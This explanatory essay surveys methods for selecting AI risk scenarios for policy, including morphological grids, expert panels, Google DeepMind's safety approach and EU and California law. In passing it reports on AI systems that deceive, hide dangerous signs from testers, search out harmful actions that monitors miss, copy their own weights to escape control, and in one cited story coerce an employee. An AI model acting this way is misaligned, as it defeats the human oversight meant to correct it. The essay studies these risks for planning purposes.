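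Even so, the number of combinations grows quickly. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law had only five parameters. Four had three values each: the most important input to AI progress (algorithms, computing power or data), the speed of development, the capability of the systems, and the number of comparable developers. The fifth had six values, covering whether the developers were companies or states and whether they competed or cooperated. This makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason directly through about four to six parameters at most, and it reports that Hua and Belfield mostly assessed the law against one parameter at a time. That takes 18 judgements, but it would not show whether a law that copes with fast progress and with state-run developers separately would fail when both occur together.

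Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, four with four values and ten with three, which gives 4^4 × 3^10 = 15,116,544 combinations. Reviewing each one for a minute, without a break, would take almost 29 years.

A grid, however large, contains only combinations of things somebody thought to list. If nobody lists the amount of computing power a powerful AI needs, the hidden inventor will appear, at best, as an unusual leading developer.

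### From 25 parameters to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations used this method for its five AI scenarios, which it worked on from August 2024 to April 2025, and has explained its choices in unusual detail. Norwegian security planners had used the method before, and the British government used it for its own AI scenarios for 2030 during the Centre's project.

The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to direct billions in AI investment. It then looked for parameters that were as independent of one another as possible and sat near the middle of the chain of causes. (The published tables list only 22 of the 25.) The team set aside ten as too far upstream, including a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan, because they matter mainly through their effects on other parameters. It set aside three more, including job losses, as too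 far downstream. Nine remained, each with a yes/no answer:

| Parameter | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI agents could make AI research and development at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models prevent catastrophic misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
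| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developer's goals even when people can no longer check the work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 operations |
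| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on AI development |

Reducing the 25 yes/no parameters to nine cut the number of combinations from about 33.6 million (2^25) to 512 (2^9), a far larger reduction than any later step achieved.

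The Centre also removed the parameter that the official cares about most. One of the ten upstream parameters was whether the leading companies' security is good enough to stop non-state thieves. The Centre reasoned that poor security matters mainly because it puts powerful models into public hands or lets China catch up, and other parameters already cover both effects. That makes sense for a general set of scenarios, but the official needs to know which futures come about through theft, because those are the ones her law could prevent. The Centre also set aside discontinuous takeoff, in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, because it expected this mainly to make misalignment more likely. Anyone who cares how much warning governments get would probably have kept it.

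Next, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could reject wherever they appeared. Rejecting a pair removes a quarter of the grid (128 combinations), and rejecting a triplet removes an eighth (64). The Centre describes four rejections:

- Scalable alignment is unsolved and AI research isn't automated. The team thought alignment would matter less here, because the AI would be less capable.
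- There is a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, but no multilateral agreement. The team thought these couldn't all be true.
- Powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy.
- The US and China are in an AI arms race, but AI research isn't automated. The team found this unrealistic.

Some combinations fall under more than one rejection, so together they remove 302 and leave 210.

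The team then sorted the remaining scenarios into about ten groups. It started from situations it considered essential, such as a contest between the US and China in which AI research is automated, the American lead is small and no treaty exists. It asked whether changing another answer, such as whether powerful open-weight models exist, would alter the lessons for decision-makers. If not, it merged the versions. The Centre acknowledges that this lost some nuance. The team had no fixed target but aimed for ten groups at most to avoid overwhelming readers.

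Finally, the team consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and deliberately left out people who worked in the AI industry. The experts' comments changed the stories. For example, the team had assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in open conflict, but after feedback that it might also settle into a long, tense rivalry, they published the scenario with an ending for each. The team also rewrote an ending of its takeoff scenario so that AI development was spread across more countries, after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released new open-weight models.

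Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) eventually published five scenarios in *Advanced AI*: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings. The team considered attaching probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously on its own terms.

### What the removals took out

Only one of the four rejections was meant to remove a contradiction, and it also removes some consistent futures. If the front-runner is American, it is at least a year ahead of every Chinese developer, so the US lead can't be narrow. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the best American developer is behind, so the US lead is less than a year, which counts as narrow. (The Centre's explanation of this rejection describes a narrow lead as one of at least a year, but such a lead wouldn't conflict with having a front-runner.) The rejection therefore discards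 every future without an agreement in which a Chinese developer leads the field by a year. An official who worries that a rival will take first place through theft needs some of those futures.

The arms race without automated research contains no contradiction either. The Centre doubted that AI would become a national security priority without the enormous gains that automated research could bring. But it seems plausible that governments could start racing because they expect those gains, and then fail to achieve them.

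The Centre says it dropped combinations with harmless open-weight models to concentrate on futures that call for a policy response and to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such models were unlikely. This makes some policies look better than they should. For example, a ban on powerful open-weight models, tested against the remaining combinations, will prevent serious harm in every future where such models exist. The published set is less one-sided, since one ending of Plateau has cheap open models in wide use and no disaster.

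The rejections also reduced the share of combinations without automated AI research, from half of the original 512 to a fifth of the 210 that remained (42 combinations). This happened because two of the rejections applied only to futures without automated research, so it isn't evidence that automated research is likely. Betz uses the term "frequency fallacy" for treating the share of models or scenarios with some feature as the probability of that feature. One example Betz gives is a study that used a collection of 162 energy scenarios to draw conclusions about which renewable energy sources were more likely to matter.

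The Centre was open about all this and didn't present its method as universal. Its choices are reasonable for a set that busy policymakers will actually read. But once a team has removed futures for being implausible or unhelpful, its scenarios no longer cover everything that is possible, and a policy that works in all five may still fail in a future the team left out.

### Letting a survey choose

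Kilian and colleagues kept all 14 parameters and used a survey to narrow the possibilities to four scenarios. They asked people to rate each value of each parameter for how likely it was and how much it would affect security and stability. They received 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 sets of impact ratings, from AI researchers, risk analysts and people they found through alignment forums, among others.

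They then combined the values in pairs and gave each pair the average of its two ratings. For example, AGI had a likelihood rating of 0.51 and a takeoff driven by open competition had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they had 1,120. They sorted these with k-means, an algorithm that puts items with similar numbers together, and that lets the user decide how many groups to make. They settled on four and wrote a story for each:

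- Balancing Act: countries turn inward, AI remains fairly weak, and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- Accelerating Change: a few technology giants gain power at the expense of governments, and advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks: general ability emerges from many simpler AI systems working together, also between about 2042 and 2062.
- Emergence: a fast takeoff happens before 2042 in a secretive programme outside the West, during an arms race.

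The averaging is hard to defend. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen alone or with the other, so the pair with AGI should score at most 0.51, and probably a good deal less. The ratings also can't be ordinary probabilities, because the likelihood ratings for the survey's three periods for the arrival of advanced AI (under 20 years, 20 to 40 years and over 40 years) add up to 151%.

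The grouping has a similar problem. K-means groups pairs that have similar scores, but those pairs wouldn't necessarily occur together. This may be why the only fast takeoff happens outside the West. Respondents rated the impact of both fast takeoff and Asia-Pacific leadership as high, but rated the impact of US or European leadership as low. The four scenarios don't include the official's runaway, in which an American company could well be the one that pulls ahead.

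A few scenarios can't represent a space with many dimensions, even if they include the extremes, so Betz would dispute the claim by Kilian and colleagues that their scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures". For example, the German electricity regulator once told grid planners to work from four scenarios, but a plan that is acceptable in all four may fail somewhere between them. Betz also uses the name "guru fallacy" for drawing probabilities from experts without showing that they have the relevant experience, which nobody has for a takeoff.

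Convergence Analysis also points out that the four scenarios can only be as predictive as the forecasts behind them. Those forecasts date from 2022, and three of the four scenarios put advanced AI after 2042. An official who used the set in December 2026 would have only one scenario in which advanced AI arrives within the next fifteen years.

### Dividing the possible with yes/no questions

An analyst can also cover every possibility by dividing the full set of scenarios in two and then dividing one of the halves again. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does this for events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. It first separates events that involved an intention to kill from those that didn't, then divides the intentional ones by whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, individuals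 or an AI. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches, so each event has exactly one place.

An analyst who asks nine yes/no questions in order and stops at the first yes has ten categories, whereas a grid that combines all the answers has 512. The first division is certain to be complete, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, but the division into states, institutions, individuals and AI is complete only if nothing else can have such an intention.

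Critch and Tsimerman tell one story for each category. In the unintentional case, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics, and most people starve as solar panels replace farmland. In the case where an AI means to kill, a social media AI uses a bag of cash and an intimidating robot to get an employee to hand over an AGI's source code. The stories make the categories easier to take seriously, but each shows only one way its category could happen. A law protecting farmland might prevent the starvation but not an accident with an engineered virus, which would also be unintentional. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, since nobody is killed.

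The official could make a similar tree for theft. She first asks whether anyone outside the company obtains a working copy of its best model before 2030. If so, she asks whether an employee knowingly helped and, if not, whether outsiders broke in. If neither happened, the copy got out in some other way, perhaps by mistake or because the AI copied itself. Counting the case where no one obtains a copy, these four categories cover every possibility. She might have missed the last one if she had started from known cases of theft. She still has to choose a story for each category and decide which ones deserve her time.

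### Reasons to plan on bare possibility

Some alignment researchers plan for failures without first showing that they are likely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates several reasons for doing this and warns that people often confuse them.

The clearest case is when something is working against the planner. Suppose ten clever people check an AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers, and the AI is searching for a harmful action that they will miss. If such an action exists and the AI is capable enough to find it, the checkers should expect the AI to propose it, even if harmful actions are a tiny fraction of all possible actions.

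The process that trains the AI is different because it isn't designed to produce a dangerous model, though it might do so by accident. If half of the models it could find were safe, there would be about a 50% chance of getting a safe one. A planner therefore needs to know how common dangerous models are, not just whether one could exist. Shlegeris admits he confused these two cases until shortly before writing the post.

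Another reason is that a solution to the worst case also works in easier cases. A cryptographer can assume that someone intercepts every message without believing it, because a method that keeps messages private even then will also keep them private in ordinary use. The worst case is also often much simpler to think about than a realistic one, as a comment on the post points out.

Alignment researchers can use this approach to test training methods. A researcher proposes a method, then tries to tell a story in which the resulting AI deceives its developers. The story can be strange, but it mustn't conflict with anything known about the world. For example, she might imagine an AI that predicts events by simulating every atom, including those in its own computer. That story fails because no computer can simulate in full detail a world that includes itself. But if the AI simulates only part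 of the world in detail and uses rougher methods for the rest, the story may work, and if it does, she has to improve the training method. This lets her test ideas on paper before anyone builds the system. The danger is that every method will fail in at least one story.

Shlegeris also discusses reasons that depend on probabilities. One is that small risks add up. Even if nobody expects a terrorist to infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, there may be a hundred other failures that are about as plausible.

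The choice of scenario also depends on where effort does the most good. If the chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research progresses, a little extra progress does about 25 times as much good when that chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. People who think disaster is unlikely should therefore concentrate on futures worse than they expect, and people who think it is very likely should concentrate on futures better than they expect, even if they don't think those futures are the most likely.

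Betz's more general argument for working with possibilities comes from climate science. *What's the worst case?* (2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probabilities, but under uncertainty they know at most what is possible. They then need a way to justify claims about what is possible, including the worst case.

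One approach is to count a future as possible only after someone has shown that it is consistent with current knowledge, but this can exclude real possibilities. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a range for sea-level rise that was too narrow because it relied on climate models that didn't properly represent the melting of the polar ice sheets, although scientists knew that melting mattered. The alternative is to rule out a future only when someone has shown that it is inconsistent with current knowledge. Betz defends this alternative in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* It may leave scientists unable to put an upper limit on warming, which Betz considers a reason to cut emissions faster.

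The second approach would keep the hidden inventor on the official's list, since nobody has shown that he is impossible, and removing him would be very difficult. Physicists ruled out every proposed way in which the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that swallows the Earth, but Betz, who thinks the collider is presumably safe, points out that there could be a way nobody has proposed. He has also suggested recognising several kinds of possibility, so that planners don't have to choose between a standard that excludes too much and one that excludes too little.

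Dethier argues in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* that the case against using probabilities may hold in some situations but not in general, and that climate models do provide evidence about probabilities in at least some cases. Katzav replies that scientists have no reliable way to tell how much a model's flaws matter. For example, climate models from around 2010 could reproduce the collapse of a major Atlantic current only if researchers added about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, caused past collapses. Nobody knew how far this distorted the models' predictions for this century, so probabilities based on them could have been badly wrong. Forecasters of takeoff are in a worse position because they have no past takeoff to compare their models with. This gives them good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but not to treat all futures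 as equally worth studying.

### When one possibility cancels another

In *Great Uncertainty*, Hansson (2004) uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that relies only on the fact that a choice may have certain consequences. Often, an equally possible consequence supports the opposite choice. Suppose the official wants strict security because a thief might start a war with a stolen model. A colleague replies that strict security might keep out the one independent researcher who would have spotted a fatal flaw in that model. Both stories are logically possible, but if nothing else supports them, the official has no reason to act on hers and ignore her colleague's.

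Planners often have evidence for a future, beyond the fact that it is possible. Hansson imagines a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill and answers that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The answer fails because "can" covers very different amounts of evidence, and the evidence that smoking kills is overwhelming. Likewise, if the official has evidence that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal models, she is no longer relying on a mere possibility. How much evidence a future needs is a question about plausibility.

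She could also compare the stakes. Hansson would take a possible harm more seriously if it is new, has no clear limits in space or time, or disturbs a complex system. A runaway takeoff meets all three conditions, while a few months' delay to a product meets none. But her colleague's story could also end in a runaway takeoff, if the researcher would have found the flaw that lets the AI escape. The worst cases would then be equally terrible, so comparing them wouldn't help her choose.

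Shlegeris's point about adversaries is a better answer. Thieves look for weak points, and a capable thief may find one that nobody would find by chance, whereas nobody is looking for ways to make a security rule exclude the one researcher who matters. So she has reason to give theft more weight, even if she can't put a number on either possibility. This argument requires some evidence that competent thieves exist, which she has because Kokotajlo's team expected that no AI company would soon be secure enough to keep China out.

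The cryptographer replies that she can prepare for the worst case without claiming that it will happen. This reasoning works well when preparing takes little effort. For example, the two-person rule for transferring a model is easy to follow and would also help against ordinary thieves. A rule that halved the speed of safety research would be much harder to justify this way, because the official would need to know roughly how likely the worst case was before she could judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

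None of these replies gives the official much reason to plan for the hidden inventor. Nobody is steering events towards him, and another unknown programmer might just as easily discover a perfect defence the same night. Preparing for him could also be very expensive, since a law that stopped him would have to cover every home computer. The official can reasonably leave him out unless someone produces evidence that a home computer could be enough.

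## Choosing futures that can be foreseen from present evidence

An analyst who selects foreseeable futures checks whether any present evidence supports each candidate. She first has to decide who must be able to foresee a future, from what evidence, and in how much detail.

Whether a future can be foreseen depends on who is doing the foreseeing, because some people have access to far more evidence than others. The four METR researchers who reported on Anthropic's faster pace spent 11 weeks at the company. They may be able to foresee a runaway that the official, who has only the redacted report, must take on trust. Even insiders are unsure of the details. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded, according to Mother Jones, that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

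People can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A forecaster may expect AI to keep improving on standard tests and still think human-level AI is far off, because the tests measure progress towards it poorly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Mechanize, the company Erdil co-founded. So besides pointing to rising scores, the official has to explain why higher scores would bring a runaway closer.

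How much detail a lawmaker needs to foresee depends on her decision. The prediction that AI will do some harm is easy to make but too vague to help her. If her law would require two people to approve any transfer of a model, she needs to foresee that an employee might copy one, but not which employee or on what day.

### How Google DeepMind sorts risks

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* how Google DeepMind chooses which dangers to work on. They focus on severe harms, meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity. For most lesser risks, they think a company should release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and then tighten its safeguards. Rules that come too early can cost a lot without protecting anyone. Their example is the American airline industry, where deregulation brought large economic benefits without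 making flying less safe.

Precautions against a severe harm have to be taken before it happens. During the Manhattan Project, for example, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation. But precautions that rest on little evidence are more likely to prove unnecessary, impractical or even harmful. Shah and colleagues call this conflict the evidence dilemma, a term they take from Yoshua Bengio and co-authors.

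To decide which harms to prepare for now, they ask what capabilities an AI would need to cause each one. If they can foresee how an AI might gain those capabilities, they start work on safeguards, even if the harm doesn't yet look likely. Otherwise, they defer the work. By the time they return to it, the worry may have proved unfounded. If it hasn't, they can design better safeguards because they will know how the capabilities arise.

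"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" plans for Exceptional AGI, an AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan covers chatbots, agents, AI systems that do AI research in much the way people do, and systems whose ideas go moderately beyond what people can easily follow.

Shah and colleagues defer the risk of goal drift, in which an AI learns so much while working that its understanding of the world changes and its goals change too, so that earlier safety training might no longer hold. The models of early 2025 learned far too little on the job for this to happen. The researchers also defer AI systems that edit their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and they defer the new dangers that superintelligence might bring because nobody yet knows what else a superintelligence could do.

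The early part of the official's runaway, in which a company's AI systems take over its research, is within the plan, but the end, in which the company has an AI that no rival or government can match, is probably outside it. She can therefore work out in some detail how thieves might take a model during the early part, but she has much less evidence for judging what they could do with the final model.

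### The five assumptions

The sorting depends on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- **The current paradigm continues.** Developers keep improving AI through more computing power, more data and better algorithms for learning and search. Shah and colleagues mostly examine the evidence for this up to 2030.
- **There is no human ceiling.** AI won't stop improving when it reaches the level of the best people, so people will need AI's help to supervise it.
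- **Timelines are uncertain.** Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so safeguards have to fit today's training methods and be ready to use at short notice.
- **Progress may accelerate.** AI that automates research could help to build better AI, which would speed up research again.
- **Progress is approximately continuous.** General capabilities don't leap ahead when computing power, data and research effort rise gradually.

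Some of these assumptions could fail with less harm to the plan than others. If the current paradigm stops making progress, much of the research becomes irrelevant, but much of the danger also goes away. If a new paradigm replaces it, Shah and colleagues admit they would have to fundamentally rethink the plan. The hidden inventor's training method might be that kind of change. Shah and colleagues leave it out because they see no mature alternative making comparable progress.

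The case for acceleration uses a simple growth model. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computing power, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.8, and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.4 months and the third about 9.1. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so there is no explosion.

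The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and co-authors estimated λ ÷ β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the median estimate was above 1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model also leaves out AI research's need for experiments as well as thought, which would slow the process, and the probable growth in computing power, which would speed it up. A runaway is foreseeable on this evidence because it has a known mechanism, though nobody knows whether the mechanism is strong enough to cause one. Shah and colleagues think that is reason enough to prepare.

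### Why continuity has to be relative to inputs

Deferring a risk is safe only if it becomes visible before it does any harm. Shah and colleagues rely on continuity for this, meaning they assume that capabilities rise fairly smoothly with inputs (computing power, data and research effort, including research by AI). They also think progress may accelerate sharply, so they don't assume that AI will improve by a similar amount every year.

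Suppose a company tests its AI each time its inputs double, and a dangerous ability takes three doublings to go from barely detectable to reliable. If inputs double every eight months, the safety team has two years to respond. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the team has three months. The company's tests would still show the same gradual rise, so progress is continuous relative to inputs, even though it would look like a sudden jump in calendar time.

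This approach can tolerate some surprises, provided they aren't too large, too frequent or too general. An AI that suddenly becomes excellent at one task will probably still be held back by the other tasks a complicated plan requires. Some evidence also suggests that sudden jumps in broad capabilities have been rare so far.

But if the safety team has three months instead of two years, it has to work much faster. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help, because safety researchers and capability researchers share many tasks, such as running experiments and building datasets. They can't say whether the two kinds of research will keep pace with each other in the longer run. They hope that each generation of AI, once it reliably has the intended goals, will help make the next one safe. Monitoring might stop a model with the wrong goals from causing a disaster, but wouldn't make it do its best work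 on safety.

A ministry can't speed up its work in the same way. AI might draft the official's law in an afternoon, but a parliament still has to debate and pass it. If that takes 18 months, two years' warning would be enough, but three months' would be far too little. She should put off planning for a risk only if she expects more warning than she needs to prepare, so she has to plan now for futures that an AI company could reasonably leave until later.

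### Grading the evidence for a scenario

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) offers a way to judge how well evidence supports a scenario without giving the scenario a probability. It lists eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and assesses 19 studies of them.

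Three raters scored each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They chose from "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided each score. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, a study with at least two scores of "reasonable" made the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if its findings counted against it. The remaining studies made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property.

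The official could use this on the last category in her tree, in which an AI copies itself out of the company. The closest property on the list is autonomous replication, which requires the AI to copy its weights to an outside server and then get itself running there. Only two of the studies tested this, and both scored "reasonable" for measuring the right thing and "caution" on the other two questions. Pan and co-authors found evidence that AI systems could replicate, which counts as weakly plausible. Black and co-authors found that models fell short on tasks that replication requires, which counts as weakly implausible. With one study on each side, the property gets the grade "speculative".

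A property can be graded speculative because every study of it is badly flawed or because passable studies disagree. Here the studies disagree, so one more good study could settle the grade. More generous raters would have called the property weakly plausible, while stricter ones would have kept it at speculative. The grade also covers both copying the AI to an outside server and the AI's ability to run itself there. The copy alone is already a serious problem for the official, so she should look for evidence on the copying alone.

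Six of the eight properties came out as weakly plausible, which matches the overall summary of the evidence for loss of control by Uuk and colleagues. Uuk and colleagues don't calculate a grade for the whole scenario, since nobody has a tested account of how the properties combine. The studies cover AI systems available up to mid-2025, and companies have released much more capable ones since. A planner in December 2026 should therefore treat the grades as a starting point for fresh tests, not as an upper limit on the danger.

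### What the law counts as foreseeable

Companies' legal duty to study AI risks also depends on whether those risks are foreseeable. The European Union's AI Act defines the systemic risks of general-purpose AI partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of the most capable models have had these duties since August 2025. The European Commission can enforce them from August 2026, including by ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

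The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to select scenarios. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories commit to developing "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they identify. Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. A company therefore can't drop it because its staff find it far-fetched. The company does have some freedom over how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

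California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers have to publish how they assess these risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft, so the official can borrow some of their wording.

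Neither law defines "foreseeable". In negligence cases, courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, and they care more about the general kind of harm than the exact sequence of events. If courts read these laws the same way, a company couldn't excuse itself by saying that it never looked for the danger. Its duties would also grow as evidence appears, because it would be hard for a company to call a danger unforeseeable after METR had described it in public. Outsiders still struggle to check whether a company has looked properly. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported that organisations such as METR got access only at the companies' discretion, and that requirements for independent audits were developing slowly.

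### Asking a panel of experts

The official can't judge all the evidence herself, so she might rely on a panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest effort to track expert opinion on AI over time. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this standing panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record).

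The panel uses slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the first results, in which the average expert expected 28% of panellists to say at the end of 2030 that the world looked most like the slow scenario, and 23% to choose the rapid one. That leaves about half for the moderate scenario.

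These numbers are easy to misread as probabilities, and the institute at first presented them that way. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute changed the wording after readers objected. Suppose one expert is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, with 23% of the panel calling it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both would answer 23%, but only the second thinks unmistakably rapid progress is possible. An official who gave the rapid scenario a quarter of her attention because of this figure would be treating it as a probability that the experts hadn't given.

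The panel is more useful when it forecasts what would follow from each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey from May and June. In the survey, a catastrophe means an AI-related disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
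| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

With differences this large, the official has good reason to keep both scenarios. The panel's latest survey, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, adds possible benefits of rapid progress, including a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Security rules that slowed AI would delay these benefits, so they matter to her too.

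A planner with a different question might merge some of the scenarios. A study led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public how AI would affect economic growth. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that respondents expected essentially no boost from slow progress and only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year from moderate progress. A finance ministry could probably treat slow and moderate progress as a single scenario.

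The reasons behind a forecast matter too, because a foreseeable future needs a mechanism. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, people who broadly agreed about the direction of AI's effects often disagreed deeply about the causes. For example, some attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others didn't. An official who sees only the average might think the panel agrees on a mechanism when its members have proposed several incompatible ones.

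She can also ask experts in advance what evidence would change their minds. In a pilot for METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely a rapid acceleration would be if AI achieved various test results. She can use answers like these to decide which results to watch for, and the experts will find it harder to explain away a result that counts against their view.

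Panels don't always shorten the list of candidates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports on a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, reading one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable, and an official who used that cut-off would still have 18 risks to plan for. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That threshold is far lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which helps explain why the study's experts sound much more worried.

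### Futures that nobody consulted can imagine

A panel can only rate the futures it is shown, and its members may share blind spots. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. One early success doesn't prove a 60% forecast wrong, but a planner who had aimed to be ready by 2040 would have been 14 years late.

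Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that long-term predictions about AI depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, such as whether technological progress speeds up, levels off or stays steady. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would become a "straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have also been misled by the curves they chose. In 2005, Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

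Averaging survey answers can make such beliefs hard to see. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected grand theories of accelerating progress and relied on expert surveys instead. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, and that people who answer questions about human-level AI are more likely to take it seriously already. They want historians, philosophers and political theorists to have a say too. They also worry that people who believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and so help make it happen.

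Fisher and Severini's advice on panels is sound, and Sarma and colleagues also recommend adding cognitive scientists and historians of technology. Their critique is strongest against predictions that reach decades ahead. It is weaker against Shah and colleagues, who state their historical assumptions openly and mostly look only five years ahead. Some of the sceptical arguments that Fisher and Severini report also look weaker now. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu claimed that AI which learns from people won't outperform them, but OpenAI's system has since solved a Millennium problem that no mathematician had solved.

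Even a well-chosen panel may leave out the gravest cases, because evidence about them is often the hardest to get. None of the studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed scored "reasonable" on whether its findings would hold in the real world. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous abilities ever will, because no responsible researcher would let an AI loose to see whether it could escape. If the official waited for strong evidence before planning for an escape, she might get it only after an AI had escaped. Sarma and colleagues warn that planners also tend to settle on comfortable futures that seem probable. They add that preparing for awkward futures often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

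Shah and colleagues can reply that they defer the gravest cases without dismissing them. If progress is continuous, they can reassess at every step and start work once they can see the danger. This is a good answer if developers do reassess, an early version of the danger shows up in tests, and there is still time to act. But an AI that could outthink its testers might hide the signs. In a runaway takeoff, the company building the AI would also see each step long before a government ministry did, and might not share what it saw.

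The official can do something about that last problem, since her ministry writes the rules. The law could require companies to tell the government when their AI systems start doing most of their research, or when a model in testing tries to copy its own weights. She could then more safely leave the late stages of the runaway out of her four scenarios. Without such a rule, she should probably use one of the four for a future she can foresee only in outline, in which the ministry learns of the runaway after someone has stolen the model.

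## Cutting the candidates to a small set, with a worked example

A selection rule usually leaves an analyst with more futures than she can study. The official has room for four scenarios, and she already has the runaway, a slower takeoff, a theft by an insider, and a version of the runaway in which her ministry finds out too late. All of them are worth studying, so she needs other criteria to choose among them.

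### What earns a scenario a place

Planners mostly use four criteria: how probable a scenario is, how much is at stake in it, how much it differs from the others in the set, and whether it could change the decision. The last is easy to overlook. Suppose that in one scenario a stolen model causes a disaster whichever law passes. The stakes are enormous, but the scenario gives the official no reason to prefer one law to another. She may still need a law nobody has drafted yet, so she should look for one before dropping the scenario.

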